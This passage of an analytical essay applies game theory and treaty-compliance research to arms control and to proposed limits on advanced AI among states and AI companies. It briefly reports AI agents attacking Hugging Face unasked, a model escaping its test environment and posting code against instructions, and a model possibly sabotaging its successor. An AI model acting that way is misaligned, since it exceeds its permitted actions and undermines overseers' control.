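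International organisations with more members last longer, and the number of firms has no clear effect on how long cartels last, even though the theory suggests that cooperation is harder in large groups. Successful organisations may attract more members, and large ones may require less of each member, as Barrett's treaty model would predict. Firms that expect a large cartel to fail may never form one, so the large cartels in the data may be unusually well organised.

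### Do states only promise what is easy?

That last possibility is a selection problem, which also affects the evidence on treaties and underlies the disagreement over why states mostly keep them. Chayes and Chayes blamed most violations on unclear wording, governments' limited ability to carry out their promises, or the time that change takes. If they are right, better information and practical help should do more good than sanctions.

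High compliance with treaties did not reassure Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, because states may comply with a treaty that changes nothing. Suppose ten countries were each going to cut pollution by 10 units anyway. A treaty requiring cuts of 10 would have perfect compliance and no effect. If a treaty instead required cuts of 30, and eight countries complied while two ignored it and cut 10 as planned, compliance would be only 80%, but pollution would fall by an extra 160 units. They called this change from what states would otherwise do the "depth of cooperation", and argued that deeper agreements create a stronger temptation to cheat and so need stronger enforcement.

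To tell whether a treaty changes behavior or attracts states that would have complied anyway, researchers need to compare members with similar states that did not join, before and after the treaty. Members of the International Monetary Fund, for example, can accept a legal duty not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. The political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that accepted it generally kept their promise. Jana von Stein objected that these countries had already been more likely to avoid restrictions, and found a much smaller effect after adjusting for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had looked similar beforehand and still found that the commitment made a difference. This suggests that selection accounts for some compliance but perhaps not all of it.

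If Chayes and Chayes are right, violations should be common where governments lack money or trained staff, and practical help should reduce them. If Downs and his colleagues are right, violations should increase when cheating becomes more profitable, even among governments that have enough of both. Evidence also comes from how states behave after a treaty ends. If they carry on as before, the treaty was probably not restraining them much.

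### Three arms control treaties

Arms control agreements are hard to make self-enforcing because a state that cheats may become too strong to punish. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers. Its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours are making the same promise.

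Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but part of its success comes from which countries chose to join. Many members never had a realistic plan to build a bomb, while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built theirs. South Africa joined in 1991, after it had dismantled its weapons. For countries that would want a bomb only if a rival had one, the treaty works like a stag hunt, and inspections assure them that their rivals aren't building one.

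North Korea had a stronger reason to defect. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and inspectors found inconsistencies in its nuclear declarations in 1992. The next year it announced it would withdraw, but suspended the decision a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and two reactors. That deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The country announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

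North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was close to a breakout, in which a member gains an advantage before the others can stop it. The treaty lets a state leave with three months' notice if it says that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, so the other members had little time to respond. Punishing North Korea also risked harming the countries best able to do it. China, its main trading partner, feared that the country might collapse. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions only in 2006, and by then North Korea had nuclear weapons, which made it harder to threaten.

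No other member left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the two decades after North Korea withdrew. This was partly because South Korea and Japan, the neighbours with most to fear, already had American protection and so had less to gain from nuclear weapons of their own.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty lasted from 1988 to 2019. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violations too. American officials later said the tests had begun in the late 2000s. If so, the first violation came several years before the public accusation.

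The main punishment available was to end the treaty, which would deter Russia only if Russia wanted to keep it. China had never been a party, so it was free to build missiles of the banned types and was building many. This made the treaty less valuable to the United States, which wanted similar missiles in Asia. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019 and about two weeks later tested a missile that the treaty would have banned, so the treaty had evidently restrained at least one side. The case fits Downs and his colleagues' argument better than the idea that violations are mostly misunderstandings, although the United States and Russia still disagree about who broke the treaty.

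New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It had a ten-year term and could be extended only once, by up to five years, so from 2021 both sides knew when it would end. In theory, a known last round should make cooperation collapse early, and it partly did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

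But both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, and American officials reported no large Russian breach, though they could not be sure without inspections. One explanation is that neither side had much to gain from exceeding them, because each already had enough weapons to destroy the other and could answer a build-up with one of its own. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal replacement. Adding weapons takes time, so it is too early to judge from the two countries' behaviour since then how much the treaty had restrained them.

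### The exits of 2025 and 2026

Changed payoffs explain the recent departures from the mine-ban convention well. The convention has banned anti-personnel landmines since 1999. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, and the last exit took effect in February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made an attack on them seem more likely and made mines more valuable for defence. Most of the more than 160 members faced no such change and stayed.

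The withdrawal rules may have encouraged these states to act early. A member normally has to wait six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when that period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. This protects civilians from a government that would abandon the ban in the middle of a war, but it also means that a country that wants to be free of the ban if it is invaded has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine, already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the text doesn't provide for suspension.

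Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the Economic Community of West African States in January 2025. The organisation had suspended them after military coups. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say the three countries then withdrew to save face. Suspension had made membership less valuable to the military governments, and the countries had formed their own alliance.

The American withdrawals are harder to explain. An order of February 2025 required the government to review its membership of every intergovernmental organisation (*Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). In January 2026 the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the United Nations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call the length of the list unprecedented, but they point out that it includes only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the country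 belongs. The handful includes the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group.

The United States also gave notice in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, at the end of 2026. It had left under President Reagan, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. The latest reversal happened because a new government valued membership differently. Neither UNESCO nor American power had changed enough since 2023 to explain it.

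Calling this a change in payoffs would let the theory explain any withdrawal after the fact. Predicting a withdrawal would require a separate measure of what a government wants, such as its election promises or its votes in the organisation. The finding that states with unusual policy preferences are more likely to leave is a step in that direction. It also suggests that in a democracy, a treaty has to be worth keeping for the opposition as well as for the government that signs it.

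## Whether an agreement between states to limit AI would hold

States that agreed to limit advanced AI would give up something that might make one of them stronger than all the others. Their aim would be to prevent or slow the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could replace human thinking in most economic and military work, or of superintelligence, which would far surpass human thinking. No states have made such an agreement, so the evidence on whether one would hold comes from models, past arms control and the early talks between the United States and China.

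### When holding back is an equilibrium

People who doubt that states could agree to limit AI often describe the race to build AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, disputes this. In its model, two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence or hold back. If neither builds, both get 0. If at least one builds, there is a probability *p* that the winner loses control of its AI, in which case both sides get −D. Otherwise, the winner gets W and the loser gets −W.

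A side that builds while the other holds back can expect (1 − *p*)W − *p*D. Holding back is better when this is below 0, or when

*p* > W/(W + D).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The table uses W = 10 and D = 90.

| What a side and its rival do | Payoff to the side if *p* is 5% | Payoff if *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the rival holds back | 5 | −10 |
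| Both build, with equal chances of winning | −4.5 | −18 |
| It holds back, the rival builds | −14 | −26 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma at 5% and a stag hunt at 20%. In the stag hunt, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but each side would still build if it expected the other to.

The cost of losing doesn't affect the threshold, because a side can't lose a race that its rival stays out of. But it does affect how much assurance each side needs. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is at least (1 − *p*)W/(*p*D). That is 44% when *p* is 20%, but 81% when *p* is 12%. When *p* is just above the threshold, a small doubt about the rival is enough to start a race.

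The threshold also depends on how leaders value winning. One reader of the essay pointed out that a decision-maker might expect superintelligence to let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If catastrophe is only twice as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises to 33%.

A bigger problem is that *p* may depend on whether there is a race. A state that builds while its rival holds back can spend longer on safety because nobody is close behind. Suppose the risk is 20% in a race but 8% for a careful state building alone. That state can expect to gain 2, so mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium. Its rival would then get −16.4 by holding back and −18 by joining the race, so it does better to stay out. This is a game of chicken, in which each side wants to be the one that builds. A secret project might instead be less careful because it has to finish before anyone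 finds it. Whether an agreement holds therefore depends on the risk a lone defector would face, which could be quite different from the risk of a race.

A clear leader may not want an agreement. A side that would win 80% of races prefers racing to mutual restraint whenever *p* is below 6.25%.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI, and ask whether they could agree to do it cautiously. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If both develop at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If one speeds up alone, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either speeds up, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. Caution on both sides is an equilibrium when

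*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(A − B).

The right-hand side is what a country gains by speeding up alone, before counting the danger. With A at 10, B at 2 and *x* at 0.2, this gain is 2.4. If the shared cost is only 1, the countries face the prisoner's dilemma of the title.

The three RAND researchers then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Let *m* be the chance that a round passes without AGI, and let *g* stand for the 2.4. While they wait, each country earns C per round if both are cautious and H if both speed up, and a country that speeds up alone earns F. If one act of speeding up makes both speed up for good, caution holds when

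*c* + *m*(C − H)/(1 − *m*) > (1 − *m*)*g* + *m*(F − H).

Suppose C is 1, H is 0.5 and F is 1.2. The agreement then holds if *m* is at least about 52%. With yearly rounds, it would hold if the chance of AGI arriving in any given year were 30%, but not if it were 50%.

This result depends on two assumptions that may not hold. First, Abraham and colleagues keep *m* fixed, but both countries may expect it to fall as research advances. They could then foresee the year in which the agreement would stop holding. Expecting no cooperation that year, neither would have a reason to comply the year before, and the same reasoning applied to each earlier year would undo the agreement from the start. Second, the result requires countries to do better by being cautious than by racing while the agreement lasts, but faster development brings products to market sooner.

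### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Each side acts on its own estimate of *p*, so one government that thinks the risk is low is enough to start a race that the other wants to avoid. Suppose side A thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% and side B thinks it is 5%. B expects to gain 5 by building while A holds back, so A expects B to build. A then expects a payoff of −26 if it holds back and −18 if it builds too, so both build.

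The disagreement also leaves room for a bargain. By its own estimate, A would be 18 better off if both held back, and B needs only a little more than 5 to agree not to build. A could offer trade or technology worth 6 a round for as long as B complied. But this gives B a reason to say it isn't worried even if it is, and A a reason to play down how worried it is.

Several countries might eventually be able to build superintelligence, and the one least worried about the risk may matter most. If ten countries could build it, and each independently had a 10% chance of having a government that judged the risk low enough to go ahead, there would be a 65% chance of at least one such government.

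Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires countries to share an assessment of the danger and to know that the others share it. It is hard to tell how close the United States and China, the two main rivals, are to meeting those conditions. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, but they don't decide what the United States signs. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump called the technology "almost completely good" while admitting that it has "some bad elements". President Xi has said that AI must stay under human control, but neither leader has given a figure for the risk.

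### When a breakout defeats patience

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that no arms control agreement on superintelligence would be stable, because states could too easily break out of it and a state that fell months behind might never catch up. The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives the probability of a successful breakout above which he would be right.

Take the usual payoffs of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Suppose a defector has a probability *b* of winning outright, which gives it 10 in every later period. If it fails, it gets 1 in every later period. Cooperation is then at least as good as defection when

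3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ[10*b* + (1 − *b*)]/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ(4 − 9*b*) ≥ 2.

| Chance that a breakout succeeds (*b*) | Lowest δ at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.91 |
| 22.2% (2/9) | 1.00 |
| Above 2/9 | None |

If a defector's chance of success is above 2/9, the agreement fails however patient the states are, because the defector's average income in later periods is higher than the 3 it would get by complying. A larger prize lowers this limit. If winning brought 100 a period instead of 10, even a 3% chance of success would make the agreement fail.

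The danger of losing control, by contrast, helps an agreement hold. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 90 in every later period, and a successful breakout has a 5% risk of causing one, the average value of success falls from 10 to 5 a period and the limit on *b* rises from 22% to 50%. At a risk of 7%, success is worth no more than complying. Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore strong if governments think superintelligence would be safe, but much weaker if they fear it.

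### How much inspection a state can accept

Verification lowers *b* by giving a secret project less time. Suppose the project has a 5% chance of succeeding in each month it runs. To keep its total chance of success below 2/9, the other parties have to find and stop it within about five months. They have a year if the monthly chance is 2%, and a little over two months if it is 10%.

States have limited time to detect a violation, confirm it and respond. Inspectors who notice something after two months may need two more to confirm it, and governments may then argue about what to do. In the dispute over the INF Treaty, several years seem to have passed between Russia's first tests and the public American accusation. A similar delay could easily destroy an agreement on AI. If AI research speeds up, a violator's monthly chance of success rises and the time available to respond shrinks, so an inspection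 system that was fast enough when states signed may become too slow.

Better information can also increase risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modelled a race in which each competitor can move faster by being less careful (*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, 2024). Learning how capable the others are can discourage competitors who are far behind from taking risks to catch up, but those who learn that they are nearly level may take more risks. Inspections could therefore reduce risk-taking when there is a clear leader but increase it when the race is close.

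An inspected state also has secrets to protect. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that the state is complying, but not so much that it makes the state less safe. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. In one of their cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, whatever inspectors learned about the country's weapons could also help its enemies plan an attack.

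The breakout model can include this loss. Suppose the state is so patient that only its average income in later periods matters, and that it loses something in every period because of what inspections expose.

| Inspection | Chance that a breakout succeeds | Cost of exposure | Average from complying | Average from defecting | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0 | 3.0 | 3.7 | No |
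| Light | 20% | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | No |
| Moderate | 10% | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Intrusive | 5% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.45 | No |

The numbers are invented, but they show why adding inspectors can either save an agreement or wreck it. If moderate inspections cost 1.2 instead of 0.8, no level of inspection would make the agreement hold.

The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is difficult for AI because the same data centre can train a commercial chatbot and a military system. An inspector who reads the code may learn how to copy it. Measuring how much computing the chips have done would reveal far less. The best inspections would therefore reveal only one narrow fact, such as whether a training run went over a limit.

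### A ban with inspectors

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published the most detailed design for a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, which is fewer than the estimated number used to train GPT-4. They would register and monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and they would ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the limits harder to check.

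The calculations in the table show why the design focuses on chips. They assume that H100s run at 40% of their top speed and that any number can work together.

| H100 chips | Time for a run of 10²⁴ calculations | Time for a run of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 29 days |

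A state that hid 1,000 chips could break the limit within a month, but a training run a thousand times larger would take those chips 80 years. If a breakout requires a run that large, inspectors can miss small clusters as long as they find large ones, which need a lot of electricity and are hard to hide.

This is encouraging, but the plan has three weaknesses. First, inspectors would need to know how many chips each country had when the agreement began. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If a country had the equivalent of a million H100s and 7% were missing from the register, it could use the missing chips to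 finish the larger run in about 14 months.

Better training methods would also reduce the computing power needed. If training became ten times as efficient, 10,000 hidden chips could do in ten months what now takes them eight years, so MIRI wants to restrict research as well. But a few researchers with a new idea are much harder to detect than a data centre, and watching them closely would require the kind of intrusion that Coe and Vaynman think states refuse.

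The third weakness is open defection, in which a government expels the inspectors and takes over the registered chips on its territory. With a million chips, it could finish the larger run in 29 days. The other members would get a clear warning from the inspectors but have very little time to respond. Members could reduce this danger by keeping fewer chips, or by building chips that stop working unless both sides keep authorising them. A limit on the number of chips would help even if nobody could monitor how each one was used.

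The plan has an advantage over most treaties in dealing with outsiders. A few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so members could deny both to countries that refused to join. The companies would lose sales, but members would be protecting themselves, which makes the threat more credible than that of a general trade embargo.

MIRI's agreement would let members intervene against a state that was about to break the limits, using force as a last resort. So even an agreement with inspectors depends partly on whether states would carry out such a threat.

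### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could work without a treaty. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert interference in training, then move on to cyberattacks on power supplies and, if necessary, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and his colleagues believe the major powers are already in roughly this position, much as nuclear powers have long been able to destroy each other.

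A state can benefit from sabotaging its rival, which makes sabotage a more credible threat than many punishments. In the earlier table, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, a state loses 14 if it holds back while its rival builds. An attack with an even chance of success reduces that loss by 7 on average, so the state is better off attacking if it expects to lose less than 7 from the rival's retaliation.

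However, an attack can be worth carrying out and still fail to deter anyone. The rival gains 5 if its project survives. If it loses 3 when the project fails, and half of all attacks succeed, it gains 1 on average, so it builds anyway. Only a success rate above 62.5% would deter it. Below that rate, the states keep building and attacking each other.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds a similar outcome in a model of the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium of the one-off game. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of striking first all make the rivalry less stable in the model. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

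Critics have disputed the comparison with nuclear weapons. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states cannot see each other's progress clearly and that sabotage may not delay a project for long. Progress towards superintelligence may be gradual and partly hidden, unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also doubt the analogy in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), and warn that threats of sabotage could make a crisis more dangerous. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence is still the best available option.

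The critics are right about the missing signal. Under nuclear deterrence, a state responds to an attack that has happened, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. The state must therefore choose between waiting for proof, which may come too late, and acting on suspicion, which may mean attacking a harmless project. The declining power in Powell's model faces much the same choice.

The threat of sabotage also makes inspection riskier. Inspectors need to know where a state's data centres are and how they work, and a saboteur needs the same information, so a state that fears attack has more to lose by letting inspectors in. An agreement could reduce this problem by defining exactly what would trigger an attack, so that a state that stayed within the limits would have less to fear from inspection.

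### The talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI but have not agreed to limit it. The Chinese commerce ministry said they held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments promised another exchange and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House said the exchange would happen "by November 2026" and the Chinese government said "in November 2026" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

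An incident channel is easy to maintain because, like the postal and telegraph unions, it requires little of its members. It could still be useful, because reports of AI systems escaping control would give both governments some of the same evidence about *p*, and a working channel would let them respond faster to a suspected breach.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that before the two governments could share reports, each would need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country was one likely trigger for a report. He also said the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, which is a small-scale version of the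 problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

Some people on the Chinese side wanted more than a hotline. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, cited a person involved in the negotiations on plans to discuss specific problems in November. It listed common definitions of serious risk and rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and called for consequences for a side that failed to report. Such consequences would be the first element of enforcement in the talks, but a government can easily withhold news of an incident that nobody else has seen.

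The American aims were similar but looser. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Gilad Abiri went further two weeks later in 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), arguing that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

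Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails". No details followed about what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

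Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

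Both countries might want to keep that promise, since neither would want a machine to start a war by mistake. But compliance would be very hard to verify, because a foreign observer can see a missile launch but not whether an officer made the decision or merely approved what a computer recommended. A country would also gain from cheating if faster decisions win battles. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines unless the limits are clearly defined.

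The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed November 27 for the promised exchange. It is not clear whether the meeting took place or what it produced.

Meanwhile, the United States and China were still competing over chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry said this broke the understandings between the two countries' leaders and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other minerals that the United States needs. According to The Straits Times, China is keeping its side of the trade truce for now while it waits to see how strictly the United States enforces the new rules.

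Because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, each country has something to offer and something to withhold. The United States could relax its chip limits in return for inspections, though more chips would make a breakout quicker. The link to trade also means a quarrel over minerals or tariffs could end the AI talks before they produced any limits to enforce. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The presidents are expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

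## Whether competing AI companies can hold each other to commitments

Unlike states, AI companies operate under governments and courts that could enforce their promises, but most of their safety promises so far have been voluntary. How well a voluntary promise holds depends on who would notice a breach, who would punish it, and whether the company would still comply if a rival did not.

### Promises that companies can relax

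At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a plan saying what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

Each company writes its own plan, sets its own thresholds and runs most of its own tests, so outsiders may never learn of a breach. Chatham House finds that regulators largely rely on what developers report or choose to show them. The commitments set no penalty, and with sixteen different plans among them, the companies lack a focal point for acting against one that breaks its word. A company that kept to a strict plan while its rivals ignored theirs would be at a competitive disadvantage. When a follow-up summit in Paris closed in February 2025, Anthropic welcomed the commitments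 but said governments needed to enforce the transparency of the plans.

A company can also rewrite its plan. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI safety levels by the time it reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it hadn't fully kept this promise. Anthropic replied that it had revised its policy in October 2024 and that the current version listed the capabilities that would require the fourth level. But that version lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised. Nobody could hold the company to its old versions, though a journalist could spot the change because Anthropic publishes them.

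The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework openly made some safeguards depend on rivals. Under it, OpenAI might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to relax its requirements only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

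A clause like this could deter a rival from relaxing first, but only if the companies themselves would be worse off if everyone relaxed. Suppose two companies each earn 10 a year while both keep a costly safeguard. If only one drops it, that company earns 12 and the other earns 7. If both drop it, accidents drive away customers and each earns 9. The clause then works like the grim trigger, and deters a company with a discount factor of at least two thirds.

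But if the accidents mostly hurt other people, both companies might earn 11 without the safeguard. The clause would then deter neither company, because the first to drop the safeguard would earn 12 for a year and 11 in every later year. Legal liability could change this. If any company that dropped the safeguard expected to pay 2 a year in damages, dropping it alone would earn 10, the same as keeping it.

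Anthropic's policy originally said the company would pause development if its safeguards fell short, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 the company replaced that pledge with a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy also describes the safeguards the whole industry would need, which could help lawmakers. The new promise may be more believable because it requires less of the company. But if every company adopted it, none would have to pause in a close race, when competition puts the most pressure on safety.

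### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can also offer to restrain itself if its rivals do the same. In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause if several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). A company risks little by offering this, because it doesn't have to stop unless the others agree. Some treaties work the same way, taking effect only after enough states have signed.

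One refusal can release every company from such an agreement. If an agreement needs six companies to accept and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all six accept is 26%. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, calls Anthropic's June offer "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". A condition that named two rivals would have a 64% chance of being met, but it would leave more companies free to overtake the ones that slowed down.

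A company that promises to slow down if the others do also has to know whether they are doing so. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic said a pause would require the leading companies to take part and to have a credible way to show that they had slowed. If each company would rather slow down as long as the others do, as in a stag hunt, reliable information about the others may be enough to sustain an agreement. If each would rather race in secret, conditional promises can bring companies into an agreement but can't make them comply.

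### The pledges of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could soon outrun people's ability to control it. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

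Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek similar limits with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and promised to adopt such evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and noted that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House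 Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation.

| Pledge | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluators with employee-like access | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, were working with such access |
| OpenAI: the same | Four organisations had agreements for narrower assessments |
| The Accord: independent evaluation | Anthropic and OpenAI had linked their arrangements to it |
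| Amodei's proposal: shared limits on pace | Anthropic and OpenAI had each called for limits, in separate statements |

Anthropic went further than OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly dispute the removals.

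These terms matter because both companies had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. They don't apply to all of Anthropic's evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, has a narrower task and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. METR's first assessment covers one training run, though it is OpenAI's largest of its kind. Apollo has a team of six for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

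Evaluators inside a company can notice things that outsiders would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model that only employees are using might also sabotage its successor. Apollo has an interest in selling this kind of evaluation, but the argument is sound, because a test at the end of development cannot prevent earlier harm.

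An evaluator still has to be independent enough to report what it finds. The companies choose their own evaluators, and some evaluators depend on them for business. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, which is Hurwicz's guardian problem again. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators and no standard for what they may see.

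Evaluators cannot punish a company, so their reports matter only if someone else acts on them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests that skilled workers can. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so.

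OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic fits this account. But OpenAI was also under political pressure after the Hugging Face attack, so the promise is weak evidence that competition for staff was the cause. Job applicants can reward a visible practice such as hosting evaluators, but they can do much less about a secret breach.

### Slowing down without waiting for rivals

After an accident, a company may want to pause for its own protection even if its rivals do not, because carrying on risks lawsuits, further break-ins and tighter regulation. OpenAI reported in July that it had paused internal access to a model that had escaped its test environment and posted code publicly against its instructions. It also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. But a company that pauses to protect itself can resume once it thinks it has fixed its own problem, and its rivals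 have no new reason to slow down.

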